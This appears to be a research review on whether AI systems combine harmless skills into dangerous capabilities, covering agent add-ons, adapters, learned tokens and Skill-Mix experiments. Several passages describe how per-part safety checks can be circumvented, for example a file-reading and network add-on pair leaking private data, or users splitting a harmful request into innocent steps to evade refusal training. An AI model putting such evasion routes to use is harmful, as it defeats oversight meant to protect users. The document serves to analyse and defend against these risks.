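# Can AI models combine harmless skills into dangerous capabilities?

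## The question and the argument behind it

Capability composition means combining an AI system's separate abilities to do something that none of them can do alone. This is usually why people want a system with several abilities. It becomes a safety problem when harmless abilities combine to produce a harmful result.

An assistant program that runs on someone's computer may accept add-ons. One add-on might read files, for example to summarise a folder of research notes, and another might send data over the network, for example to update an online calendar. Neither can leak private data on its own, because the file reader cannot send what it reads and the network add-on has nothing private to send. With both installed, the assistant can read a private file and send it to a stranger. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) use this pairing in *When Safe Skills Collide* to explain how checking add-ons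 one at a time can approve both, and then count such pairs in a public registry.

The leak can happen only if the assistant can use both add-ons in one session with no barrier between them. A program might well prevent it by asking the user to confirm each transmission, or by letting the network add-on contact only a short list of addresses. Something must also trigger the leak, such as a careless instruction.

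In this case, the owner can at least list what is installed. Much of what a modern AI system can do comes from training, though, and nobody has a list of those abilities. The question is whether these abilities combine in the same way and, if so, whether the usual safety methods would catch it.

### Language models and agents

A large language model is a neural network (a program made of layers of simple connected units) that produces text. The strengths of the connections are numbers called weights, and training adjusts them to improve the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training. In pre-training, developers run enormous quantities of text, and often images and audio, through the network for weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad knowledge that isn't specialized for any task. Supervised fine-tuning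 continues the training on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as a collection of questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts at tasks, and training makes attempts that score well more likely and those that score badly less likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often do the scoring by checking whether an answer is correct.

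Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought.

An AI agent is a model plus software, called scaffolding, that lets the model act. The scaffolding typically runs a loop in which the model writes a request to use a tool such as a web browser, the software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model writes its next request. This doesn't change the model's weights, so an agent can gain an ability as soon as someone installs a new tool.

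Agent skills, like the add-ons in the opening example, are one common way of doing that. The open standard Agent Skills defines a skill as a folder containing a short description and instructions, and optionally scripts and reference material. The AI company Anthropic introduced the format, and its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains how loading works. At start-up, the software puts the name and description of every installed skill in the system prompt, the standing text that comes before the user's first message. If a skill looks relevant to the task, the agent reads the full instructions, then any further files they point to. It can run a bundled script without reading it. All installed skills are therefore available in the same session. This is part of their appeal, and Anthropic describes them as composable.

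Anthropic advises installing skills from trusted sources and thoroughly auditing any others, with particular attention to code and connections to outside servers. This is sensible protection against a malicious skill, but neither skill in the file-and-network pair is malicious.

### Skills, capabilities and modules

*Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities* (2025) points out that researchers use the word "skill" in two ways. People who build agents mean separate tools that the agent calls while it runs, whereas people who study language models often mean abilities that the network acquired in training. A definition that covers both is a reusable ability to do one kind of operation, such as applying a rule or reading a file. The narrower term "agent skill" refers to the installable package. An atomic skill is one that experimenters choose to treat as having no smaller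 parts, though it may not match any real unit inside the model.

A capability is what a system can accomplish in a given setting, often by using several skills. An agent with both add-ons can leak a document, but if its network cable is unplugged, it loses that capability while keeping both skills. In security papers, the word often covers the small operations as well. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, counts speech recognition and database queries as capabilities, and Wang and colleagues count file reading as one.

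A module is a separable unit that holds a skill. It can be a part of the network, an adapter (a small set of extra weights trained for one task and attached to an existing model), a learned token (an artificial "word" whose numerical code is trained to trigger one behaviour), or a folder of instructions and code. The survey *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) separates the computing that modules do from routing, which selects the modules for a given input, and from aggregation, which combines their contributions. Aggregation can mean averaging the modules' outputs or feeding one module's output into the next.

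A model may have a skill, such as translation, without any identifiable part of the network being responsible for it. This makes it difficult to remove one skill and leave the rest.

### Recombination, recall and new skills

Composition means using two or more skills together so that one depends on or constrains another. Doing two unrelated jobs in a row does not count. The simplest form appears in the title of Yuan, Chen and colleagues' paper, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, where one operation, g, acts on an input and another, f, acts on the result. If g deletes the first letter of a word and f reverses a word, then f(g("cat")) is "ta", while g(f("cat")) is "ac". Someone who knows both operations still has to get the order right, which neither operation specifies. Skills can also constrain each other without being applied in sequence. For example, a sentence that has to be both a metaphor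 and a clear safety warning is harder to write than either alone, because each requirement limits the ways to meet the other.

A recombination is a composition that did not occur in training. Suppose someone asks a model to drop the first letter of "cat" and reverse the rest, and the model answers "ta". If its training text contained many examples of the two operations together, the model may be recalling a familiar pattern. If the text contained each operation but never the two together, the answer is a recombination. If reversal never appeared in training in any form, the model has acquired a new skill, perhaps from examples in the request.

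The answer is "ta" in every case, and only the training history differs. When a model has been trained on a large share of the public internet, nobody can search that history for every disguised version of a combination. Researchers have two ways around this. The first is to train a model on data they control, withhold the combination, and test for it afterwards. Success on such withheld combinations is called compositional generalization. *Skill-Mix* (2023) uses the second, which relies on the number of possible combinations. The number of sets of k skills drawn from a list of N grows roughly as N to the power k, and a list of 100 skills contains about 75 million different sets of five. Training text is unlikely to have covered most of them, so a model that does well on sets picked at random is probably doing more than recalling. This argument is probabilistic, so it cannot establish that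 any particular set was new.

A model may fail at a task that combines skills because it lacks one of them or because it can't join them. To distinguish these cases, *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring, before any further training, how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each step when someone else joins the steps, for instance by supplying the intermediate results. Qu calls a model "composition-limited" if it can do the steps but almost never produces the whole solution. If it also fails at some of the steps, it lacks at least one of the skills, or has it only unreliably, and probably has to be taught it.

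RL can stall in either situation because it can only reward a solution that appears among the model's attempts.

Qu gives several cautions about these measurements. A model that fails a hundred times might still succeed on the next attempt. If it fails a step, the researchers may have divided the task up badly. If it solves the whole task but fails the supposed steps, it may be using another method or recalling a solution. A high rate of complete solutions could also come from either recombination or recall, and telling them apart again requires knowledge of the training data.

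### Where parts combine, and who combines them

A model can combine skills internally, with the result of one learned operation feeding into another between its first and last layers. It answers without writing any intermediate text, so a person or a filter can check only the request and the answer.

The skills can also combine in the model's written reasoning. The model writes "at", then reverses it. Each step is now a small task with its input already written down, so a model that cannot combine the skills without writing out the steps might do it this way. A monitor can also read the steps to see how the model reached its answer, at least if they reflect that process.

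Finally, the combination can happen in the software around the model, and it may then involve abilities and facts that the weights never held. This software can fetch a document, run a script on it and pass the output to another program. No single part has to be especially capable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the possibility that separate narrow systems for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesizing chemicals could together form an automated process that designs dangerous compounds, a task far outside the scope of each one.

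Where a model combines skills matters because most controls act in only one place. A developer who removes hazardous documents from the training data changes what the weights contain, but doesn't stop a search tool from finding the same documents later.

The model, a user or an orchestrating program can do the combining. A model may combine skills unprompted during a task that nobody expected to require it. A user may plan the work, ask a series of innocent-looking questions, possibly on different days, and put the answers together, in which case the model doesn't need to be able to combine skills itself. Bengio and colleagues note that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by breaking a request into smaller steps. An orchestrating program is ordinary code that sends pieces of a job to several models or agents and assembles the results. Training a model to refuse harmful requests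 helps most when the harmful purpose is visible in the request, which it may never be if a patient user or an orchestrating program divides up the work.

### The argument

The worry comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Models store at least some of what they learn as parts that are usable outside the setting in which they learned them.
2. Models can combine such parts in ways that their training never showed.
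3. Some dangerous capabilities consist of parts that are each harmless.
4. Part-level controls, which judge or remove one document, fact, skill or module at a time, leave the combination unjudged.

Therefore a system can pass every part-level check and still be dangerous.

For agent skills, premise 1 holds almost by design, since a folder of instructions works wherever someone installs it. For abilities in the weights, it is an empirical claim about how networks learn. It would be false if a model that had mastered a rule in one kind of problem had to relearn it for the next. More likely, abilities carry over to similar settings but fail in distant ones.

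Premise 2 would be false if every apparent recombination turned out to be recall, or if models that could do each step never joined the steps until somebody trained them on that exact combination. It can also hold for pairs of skills and fail for long chains. Suppose a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time, the errors are independent, and joining the steps adds no errors. It then completes a two-step task about 90 percent of the time and a twenty-step task about 36 percent of the time. So a model could recombine skills freely and still be unable to finish any task long enough to be dangerous. Even if premise 2 were false, part of the problem would remain, because a user or an orchestrating program can supply the combination that the model cannot.

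Premise 3 is false if every dangerous capability contains at least one fact or technique that is dangerous by itself and that a careful reviewer would pick out. Removing that ingredient would then be enough. The premise also depends on what counts as a part, since each word of a weapon design is harmless even though the whole design is not. It is meaningful only if the parts are the size that real controls handle, such as a document or an installable package. What counts as harmless also depends on the definition. Wang and colleagues call an add-on individually safe when its own permissions match none of ten forbidden patterns, and they state that this does not make it benign. The premise may therefore hold for leaked files but fail for a biological weapon, for example, so each field needs its own evidence.

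Premise 4 is more or less true by definition for controls that judge each part in isolation. Spera gives a formal proof for an abstract model of such systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reaches the same view from practice, arguing that agents that each pass their own evaluation may still fail as a group, so the assembled system should be tested. But a part-level control can block a combination without judging it, if it removes something that every dangerous version needs. A ban on all add-ons with network access would stop the leak in the opening example, but it would also stop the calendar from updating. How much usefulness people will give up for that kind of safety varies greatly between settings. A reviewer could instead judge each new add-on against everything already installed, which would also work, but this is a set-level control, one that judges everything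 the system has available at once.

The conclusion is that a system *can* pass every check and still be dangerous, which is a weaker claim than that many systems do. It also concerns what a system could do, whether or not it does. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish between finding that a pair of add-ons makes a forbidden action possible and finding that a model with both installed actually attempts it.

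## How separately learned skills are stored and reused

A neural network that learns one task and then trains on another often loses much of its ability at the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. For example, a network that has learned to translate French may get steadily worse at it if it then trains only on German.

This happens because the two tasks share weights, and training on the new task moves each weight in whatever direction reduces the error on that task alone. Let g_A be the gradient of the error on the old task A, a list of numbers giving how fast that error rises as each weight increases. Let g_B be the same list for the new task B. One small training step on B subtracts η·g_B from the weights, where η is the step size. The error on A then changes by approximately

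−η (g_A · g_B)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If the sum is positive, practising B also improves A. If it is negative, A gets a little worse, and training takes thousands of such steps.

Developers can mix old examples into the new training (replay), or penalize changes to the weights that mattered most for old tasks. They can also give the tasks separate weights. Every product in the sum then contains a zero, so training on B does not affect A.

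Separate modules became popular in continual learning, the study of systems that learn tasks one after another, partly because they protect skills already learned and partly because a later task might use an earlier module. Only the second benefit is relevant to the premise that models store skills in a form usable elsewhere, because a design can protect a skill without making it easier to reuse.

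### Separate parts of one network

Progressive networks, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2016, add a new column of layers for each task and freeze the old columns. The new column receives the old columns' intermediate results as extra inputs, and training determines how much it uses them. Whoever runs the network selects a skill by specifying the task. The drawback is that the network grows with every task.

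PathNet, from 2017, uses a network of fixed size. Each layer contains a pool of small modules, and a path through the network uses a few from each pool. An evolutionary search trains competing paths and replaces the worse ones with altered copies of the better ones. After each task, PathNet freezes the modules on the winning path, and paths for later tasks can include them.

In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested when this kind of separation makes a difference. They used recurrent networks, in which units feed their results back into themselves at the next time step. Each network learned task A, then task B, then returned to task A. Each task gave the positions of six plants on a circular dial in summer and winter, with a fixed angle between each plant's two positions. Task B used six new plants, and its angle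 was the same as task A's, slightly different or very different.

One design was a single network of 50 recurrent units. The other had two groups of 25 units that shared an output layer, with task A's inputs going to one group and task B's to the other. The researchers also varied the size of the initial weights, from a thousandth of the usual size to double it. A network with large initial weights can learn a task while its activity stays spread over many dimensions. When the weights start small, training has to build the activity patterns almost from nothing, and they end up compressed into a few dimensions.

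All the networks learned both tasks well. With large initial weights, the two designs also retained task A about equally well. With small initial weights, the single network lost accuracy when it returned to A, especially when B's angle was very different, and its answers shifted towards B's angle. The divided network showed little of this interference at any setting. It had fewer recurrent weights (1,850 against 3,100), so extra capacity can't explain its advantage. Sending all inputs to both groups reduced that advantage, so the routing also contributed.

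Although the divided network protected earlier learning, it carried little over from A to B, even when the angle was identical. This isn't surprising, since the group that handled B had never received A's inputs. Korte and colleagues argue that similar tasks should ideally overlap and dissimilar ones stay separate. Their networks were tiny and learned only two tasks, and changing the initial weights also changes how training proceeds. We therefore can't tell from these results how much a large language model would gain from separate parts.

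### Policies that a controller can call

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. An option is a policy packaged so that something else can call it. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, restate the standard definition, which has three components:

- an initiation set, the situations in which the option can start
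- a policy, which chooses the actions while it runs
- a termination function, which decides in each situation whether to hand control back

An option for opening a drawer might start whenever the robot's gripper is near the handle and stop when the drawer is open. Developers add a skill by training another option. A controller selects an option that can start in the current situation, and it combines options by running them one after another.

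Qin and colleagues showed what happens without the stopping rule, using a simulated robot arm controlled by four modules that took turns on a fixed clock. They compared the modules with a single policy trained on the same budget. Among episodes in which the arm reached the arrangement of objects that counted as success, that arrangement was still in place at the end in 73.4 percent of episodes with the single policy and 2.3 percent with the rotating modules. Restoring a stopping condition improved the result for every random seed. The four modules turned out to be policies for the whole task under different labels, so the experiment didn't test combining true sub-skills. It does show that storing competent policies isn't enough if control passes between them at the wrong moment.

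Options normally run one at a time, which is awkward if a task needs two skills at once. In *Learning to Compose Skills*, Sahni, Tejani and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in a game like Pac-Man, where an agent had to collect or evade red, green and blue objects. They trained six skills, one for collecting and one for evading each colour. Each skill had its own network, and all six shared a final layer that turned a skill's internal summary of the situation into an action. After about three million training steps in total, the researchers froze the skill networks and the shared layer, then trained a small composition layer that combined the summaries from two skills into a new summary for the combined task.

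Combining skills differed most clearly from switching between them when the agent had to evade two enemies. A controller that chose one skill at a time failed to learn this task, since fleeing the red enemy can lead the agent straight to the green one. The composition layer took both enemies into account and learned the task.

The researchers also tested combinations that the composition layer had not been trained on. They trained it on other "collect this while evading that" tasks, then tested it on collecting blue while evading green. It earned an average reward of 0.45 without further training, and a little more training brought that close to the best possible. In the equivalent test for collecting red and then green, the average reward was 0.53. When they stacked two composition layers to collect one object while evading two enemies, the agent succeeded only about half the time at first,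 with an average reward of 0.01.

This is good evidence of reuse, because the skill networks could not change while the agent learned the new combinations. But Sahni and colleagues gave the agent the right skills for each task and told it what kind of combination the task required. When they supplied skills for irrelevant objects, the agent learned almost nothing. An agent that had to find the right pair of skills itself would face a harder problem.

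As a collection of skills grows, the policies that already use it also need to keep working. *Policy Compatible Skill Incremental Learning*, a 2025 paper, keeps skills separate from the policies that call them, so developers can update either one. When a policy calls a skill, an interface selects the available skill that produces the most similar behaviour. An older policy can therefore use a newer skill without retraining.

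### Small additions to a fixed language model

Large language models are expensive to retrain, so developers often keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of added ones. LoRA, a widely used kind of adapter, adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, so that the layer uses W + BA. Only B and A change during training. A developer can store the pair as a file and load it only for tasks that need it, perhaps for safety.

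A task vector similarly stores a skill as the difference between a model's original weights and its weights after the whole model is fine-tuned. Adding this difference to the original model restores the trained behaviour. Someone who wants two skills can add two task vectors, or two adapters, to the same model, but the result may not work well because the two sets of changes can interfere with each other.

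In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) add words to a model's vocabulary without changing any of its weights. Each skill neologism is a short series of learned tokens, and each token is a list of numbers. Every training example requires the new skill, usually together with skills the model already has, and training adjusts only the new tokens until the answers improve. A user can then select the skill by putting its tokens in the prompt where its name would go, or combine two skills by including both sets of tokens.

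The researchers first tried this on strings of digits. They taught a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, seven operations, such as sorting the digits or adding one to each. They then froze the model and trained tokens for two more operations. "Shift" moves each digit one place to the right and the last digit to the front, and "parity" replaces odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1. In each run, they left one of the old operations out of the token training, then tested the new operation in combination with the one they had left out.

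When the training examples combined up to three operations, the parity tokens worked with the withheld partner 85 percent of the time on average, and the shift tokens 72 percent. When the tokens had trained only on the new operation by itself, the figures were 36 and 46 percent. The results for each partner are more revealing than these averages:

| Withheld partner | Parity, trained alone | Parity, trained in mixtures | Shift, trained alone | Shift, trained in mixtures |
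|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort ascending | 15% | 73% | 48% | 52% |
| Sort descending | 6% | 80% | 51% | 46% |
| Add one to each digit | 0% | 88% | 40% | 92% |
| Subtract one from each digit | 0% | 86% | 42% | 87% |
| Leave digits unchanged | 99% | 89% | 46% | 87% |
| Odd to 1, even to 0 | 95% | 91% | 51% | 70% |

The parity tokens that trained alone worked in combination with only two other operations. One leaves the digits unchanged, and the other, applied before or after parity, gives the same string as parity alone. So the model had learned an operation from these tokens that it could hardly combine with anything, though it could combine it after training in mixtures.

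The shift results have a similar problem. In half of the tests with sorting, the sort comes last, which erases the effect of any earlier shift. A model that ignored the shift would score about 50 percent, and the shift tokens scored roughly that with both kinds of sorting, even after training in mixtures. They combined well with adding and subtracting, but these results give no evidence that they combined with sorting.

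The researchers also put the shift and parity tokens, which they had trained separately, into the same prompt. At every string length they tried, the model did better with these tokens than with 10 to 100 worked examples of each operation.

They then moved to ordinary language, using the Skill-Mix test, which requires a model to show several named skills in one short text. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and chose two skills it did badly at. One was modus ponens, an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". The other was statistical syllogism, which argues from what is usually true to a particular case.

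GPT-5 wrote 300 training examples for each target skill. A hundred used the skill alone, a hundred combined it with one other skill, and a hundred combined it with two. These other skills came from a set of four, including red herrings and spatial reasoning. No example included both target skills. Each target skill received 20 new tokens, which replaced every mention of its name in the prompt.

The test consisted of 50 requests for a text that showed both skills, and GPT-5 graded the responses. A LoRA adapter, a trained prefix and a neologism, each trained on one skill, all brought the model to similarly high accuracy on that skill but not on the other. Berthon and colleagues report that the model reached high accuracy on both skills at once when the prompt contained both sets of tokens, although the two sets had never been trained together.

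The result supports reuse, but it is a fairly easy case. Both skills are short forms of argument, and a text can contain one after the other without either depending on the other's result. With 50 requests, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. GPT-5 both wrote the training answers and graded the results, so it may have favoured texts that resembled its own. The experiment compared the pair of neologisms with single adapters, but adding the two adapters together would have been a closer comparison.

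It is also unclear how much of a skill the new tokens contain. In the digit experiment, the 20 tokens consisted of 17,920 numbers, while the LoRA adapter had about 2.9 million. Tokens like these can only steer computations that the fixed weights can already perform, so the new task has to be reasonably close to what the model learned in pre-training. The tokens may identify something the model could nearly do already more than they store the skill itself.

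Some ordinary words seem to work this way. The XOR operation outputs 1 when two bits differ, and XNOR outputs 1 when they match. Berthon and colleagues gave four open models three worked examples of one of these operations. Adding the word "XOR" improved accuracy substantially, more than a written description of the rule did, while adding "XNOR" didn't help. "XOR" is about 15 times as common in recent text, so they suggest that it appeared often enough in training for the models to associate it with the procedure. Two words aren't much evidence that frequency matters, but the XOR result suggests that a model without purpose-built modules can store a procedure under a name.

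In a follow-up on string manipulation, *Reasoning with Neologisms* (Berthon and van der Schaar) compared the tokens with fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning caused catastrophic forgetting of earlier skills. The tokens could not cause this because they left the model's weights unchanged. The skills they taught also combined with existing ones, including in combinations outside the training data. Fine-tuned models combined skills better, but the gap narrowed as the models got larger. A developer adding a skill to a small model might therefore have to choose between keeping old skills intact and getting the new one to combine well with them.

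### Libraries that agents write for themselves

An agent can also store what it learns outside the model. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, writes programs for tasks and saves them to reuse later. Other agents write instructions in the agent-skill format. In both cases, the agent adds a skill by saving a file. It typically selects a skill by its description, as it would an installed one, and combines skills by following several sets of instructions or by having one program call another. Because the weights never change, adding a skill doesn't make the model forget others, but the agent can still overlook a useful file or write a bad one.

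*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on 20 practical tasks, such as filling in court forms and checking software for vulnerable components. A language model received the instructions for a task and one example, and wrote skills for it. A fixed agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used those skills on several versions of the task with different data. The agent succeeded 10.17 percent of the time without skills and 74.50 percent of the time with skills written by people. The researchers chose tasks that depended on skills, so the gap would be smaller for everyday work.

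Self-written skills helped much less. The best method closed about 45 percent of the gap. Methods that revised a skill after outside feedback improved over several rounds, but a model that relied on its own criticism tended to drift away from a good solution. The skills helped most with tasks that had a clear, repeatable procedure, and sometimes worsened performance on open-ended ones.

An agent also has to use a skill, and do so correctly. When one of the six models in the study wrote the skills, the agent invoked those from the most elaborate method most often, 83 percent of the time, but had the lowest accuracy with them, 16.67 percent. It reached 34 percent accuracy with skills from the method with teacher feedback, though it invoked only about half of them.

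Zhong and colleagues tested each skill on new versions of the task the model had written it for. This is the kind of reuse that premise 1 requires, but only within the same task. We can't tell from their results whether a skill written for court forms would help with a task that combines form filling with web research.

### Models without labelled modules

All of these systems store skills in identifiable places because someone designed them that way. An ordinary language model has no such boundaries. It might learn to reverse a list in Python and to reverse a word in English as two unrelated skills, each tied to the kind of text in which it appeared. If so, Premise 1 would be largely false for the abilities in its weights.

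The digit experiment gives this objection some support. The LoRA adapters were nearly perfect when the new operation appeared with partners from their training, but did worse than the other methods when the partner was new. They had learned the operation in a form that depended on the familiar partners. Once the neologisms grew longer than 20 tokens, they also began to do worse with new partners, while staying nearly perfect with familiar ones. Extra capacity apparently made it easier to learn particular combinations instead of a general rule. A large language model has vastly more capacity than the adapters or the neologisms, but it also sees far more varied text, which favors learning general rules.

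To show that a model without built-in modules reuses skills, researchers would have to control where it learns them. They could teach it an invented rule in one kind of problem and test it in another. They would need to make sure that the test answers depend on the rule, which is easy to get wrong, as the parity and shift results show. A control model that never learned the rule should fail the same test, or at least need much more practice.

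Success would not show whether the model used one stored skill for both kinds of problem or a separate copy for each. The researchers could test this by changing the rule through further training on the first kind of problem and seeing whether the model's answers change on the second. They could also look for internal units that carry out the rule and switch them off. If there is one shared skill, performance should fall on both kinds of problem and stay about the same on tasks that don't need the rule. Two copies would support premise 1 as well as one would, provided that the model can use the skill in new settings. But anyone trying to delete the skill would have to remove both copies.

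Some behavioural evidence comes from the digit experiment's base model, before it received any new tokens. It had no separate module for each operation, and the researchers had withheld a quarter of the possible three-operation combinations from its training. On strings of four digits, it scored 97 percent on the withheld combinations and 98 percent on the familiar ones. On strings of nine digits, a length it had not trained on, it scored 58 percent on the withheld combinations and 74 percent on the familiar ones. So the model could use the operations in new combinations, though less reliably as the problems got harder. The exception was reversing the digits, a skill the model had tied to the string lengths in its training. The researchers left reversal out of their later tests with withheld partners.

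## Evidence that models combine skills they were not shown together

The digit model's success on withheld combinations gives premise 2 only limited support, because the model knew just a handful of operations and learned them from data written to teach them. *Skill-Mix* offers evidence about models trained on much of the internet, based instead on the number of possible combinations.

### A paragraph that has to show several skills

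The researchers compiled 101 skills, each with an entry or listing in Wikipedia, and 100 fairly rare topics such as sewing, beekeeping and dueling. The skills included metaphor, red herring, self-serving bias and everyday physics. They left out skills that turn up in almost any text, because a model might use them by accident.

For each request, a program draws k skills and one topic at random. The model receives definitions and examples of the skills, writes a short passage that shows all of them, and gets one chance to improve it. The passage can have at most k − 1 sentences, so at least one sentence has to show more than one skill.

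In one case, GPT-4 had to combine metaphor, everyday physics, self-serving bias and statistical syllogism in a text about dueling. It wrote the boast of a duelist who says his victory is as certain as an object's fall, calls himself nimble because most duelists of his reputation are, and would blame any defeat on uneven ground. The researchers tried some four-skill requests themselves and needed more than seven minutes for each.

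A second model grades the passage. It gives one point for each skill shown, and one point each for keeping to the topic, making sense and staying within the length limit. In the table, a request counts as a success if at least one of three attempts earned every point. The strict scores give no credit for a skill the passage names, and they leave out the 17 most common skills. The last column estimates how many passages in a large training corpus show the skills and topic of an average request.

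| Skills requested | GPT-4, ordinary scoring | GPT-4, strict scoring | Matching passages in the corpus, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 95% | 23,000 |
| 3 | 68% | 66% | 330 |
| 4 | 52% | 48% | 5 |
| 5 | 36% | 12% | 0.07 |
| 6 | 29% | 8% | 0.001 |

These results date from 2023, when most other models struggled to combine even three skills. For example, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, an open model from Meta, earned full marks on 2 percent of three-skill requests under ordinary scoring.

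### Could the answers be recall?

The last column comes from a short calculation. Let p be the average share of short passages that show a given skill, q the share that are about a given topic, and L the number of passages in the corpus. If skills and topics occur independently of each other, the expected number of passages that match an average request is at most

pᵏ · q · L

To estimate these quantities, the researchers had GPT-4 judge random passages from RedPajama, an open dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). After removing the common skills, they estimated that p was at most 0.0144, q at most 0.0022 and L at most 50 billion. Each additional skill therefore divides the expected number of matches by about 70.

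The corpus would contain at most 7 percent of the possible combinations of five skills, but GPT-4 succeeded on 12 percent of requests to combine five. Even if GPT-4 could recite every combination in the corpus, recall would explain at most 7 of those 12 percentage points. With six skills, recall would explain almost none of its successes. The researchers found no similar evidence for any other model.

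This argument also requires the skills to be rare and not to cluster in the same texts, because the number of combinations alone isn't enough. With 84 skills left and 100 topics, there are about 3 billion possible five-skill requests, which 50 billion sentences could in principle cover. The researchers checked only whether pairs of skills occur independently. Suppose the skills occurred in only half of all passages, at twice their average rate there. Pairs would then be twice as common as the calculation assumes, sets of five 16 times as common, and sets of six 32 times as common. Recall could then explain all of the five-skill successes, but less than half of the six-skill ones.

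The bounds also depend on the size of the corpus. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, which may well have been larger than RedPajama. A corpus twice as large would raise the five-skill bound to 14 percent, above GPT-4's score. The six-skill bound is much safer, since the corpus would have to be about 80 times larger for the bound to reach GPT-4's 8 percent.

The argument depends mostly on the six-skill result, which comes from very few texts. The strict score seems to cover only the requests that happened to contain no common skill, which would be about 32 of the original 100. A score of 8 percent would then be two or three successes.

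The grading is another weakness, because GPT-4 graded its own work. When LLaMA-2-70B-Chat graded itself, it gave full marks on 47 percent of three-skill requests, compared with the 2 percent GPT-4 had given it. The researchers noticed a smaller bias of the same kind within the GPT family. Human graders would not easily fix this, since five language researchers disagreed with each other about as much as GPT-4 differed from their average, though they were stricter than GPT-4 about whether a passage made sense.

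Overall, it is likely that GPT-4 wrote some combinations it had never read. How often it did so is much less certain.

### Why better prediction should bring new combinations

A few months earlier, Arora and Goyal (2023) had given a reason to expect this result in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. They start from the fact that understanding even an ordinary sentence requires several skills. In their example, city councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. To work out who "they" are, a reader has to connect the pronoun to a noun, understand "because", and know something about councils and demonstrations.

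The theory treats text as a collection of passages, each requiring a few skills drawn at random from a very long list. Here, a model understands a passage if it can answer multiple-choice questions about it, such as "Who feared violence?"

The theory then connects understanding with the quantity that training reduces, the error in predicting the next word. Part of this error is unavoidable, because a writer could have continued in several ways. The rest, the excess error, reflects what the model has failed to learn. In experiments with the Chinchilla models, other researchers found that

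error = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The unavoidable part is 1.61. If N and D both grow tenfold, the rest falls by roughly half. Arora and Goyal assume that the model's wrong answers about passages fall at about the same rate.

A model with a low average error rate could still get a particular skill wrong almost every time. But each passage draws its skills at random, so if few passages fail, only a few skills can fail in most of their passages. Arora and Goyal use this to prove guarantees of the form "at least 80 percent of skills fail in at most 16 percent of their passages".

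The same proof covers combinations of skills. Suppose that a model fails on 10 percent of passages, and a model ten times larger, trained on ten times the data, fails on 5 percent. If the passages are joined at random in twos, the larger model fails somewhere in at most 10 percent of the joined passages. If each original passage required six skills, each joined passage requires twelve, which make six pairs. The larger model therefore fails no more often on six pairs of skills than the smaller model did on six single skills, so the guarantee that held for the smaller model on single skills holds for the larger model on pairs. Another tenfold increase in model size and data extends the guarantee to sets of four skills, and another to sets of eight.

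Arora and Goyal imagine a list of 10,000 skills and a model that is good at individual skills after training on 10 billion tokens. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens should then be good at combining most sets of eight skills. There are more than 10²⁷ such sets, so its training data can contain only a tiny fraction of them. The intuition is that new text is full of new combinations of skills, so a model that predicts new text well must be able to handle them somehow.

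The theory doesn't explain how a network combines skills. It starts from the experimental finding that larger models predict unseen text better, and derives what follows if skills are mixed at random. Its guarantees apply to most sets of skills, without identifying which ones, and only in text like the training text. They also concern understanding a passage, whereas Skill-Mix requires writing one. The theory provides little evidence about combinations of skills from two fields that people rarely write about together, though such combinations could matter a great deal for safety.

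### Teaching small models to combine

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, tested whether fine-tuning, rather than scale, could teach models to combine skills, which could make small models a concern too. They split the Skill-Mix list into 53 literary and rhetorical skills and 48 held-out skills, such as logic, everyday physics and reasoning about other people's minds. They then used GPT-4 to write about 14,000 short texts for fine-tuning. The texts with a single skill covered the whole list, but those with two or three skills used only the 53 literary and rhetorical ones, so the fine-tuning data included the held-out skills only one at a time.

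The table shows the share of requests on which LLaMA-2-13B-Chat earned full marks. As before, the best of three attempts counted, and the model got no credit for a skill that its text named.

| Texts used for fine-tuning | 2 held-out skills | 3 held-out | 4 held-out | 5 held-out | 4 from the whole list | 5 from the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
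| One skill | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One or two skills | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| One, two or three skills | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% | 15% | 6% |

The model improved most at combining two or three held-out skills, although none of its fine-tuning texts had combined them. It also improved at combining four skills, though no fine-tuning text contained that many. It barely improved at combining five held-out skills, but Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a smaller model from another company, rose from 1 to 13 percent.

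Training on single-skill texts made LLaMA use each skill much more reliably but hardly helped it use three or more at once, so its main obstacle was combining the skills. Mistral gained more from single-skill texts, going from 8 to 20 percent on three held-out skills. The results therefore differ between the two models on whether practising skills separately is enough. Experiments with reinforcement learning test this more directly.

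Zhao and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Fine-tuning on a random sample of 8,000 texts that included three-skill examples worked better than fine-tuning on roughly 10,000 texts with one or two skills, so the amount of data wasn't responsible. Claude 3 Opus, a model from Anthropic, regraded the texts in case GPT-4 had favoured a model trained on GPT-4's writing. For combinations of three skills from the whole list, the scores Claude gave rose from 7 to 57 percent after fine-tuning, a larger gain than under GPT-4's grading.

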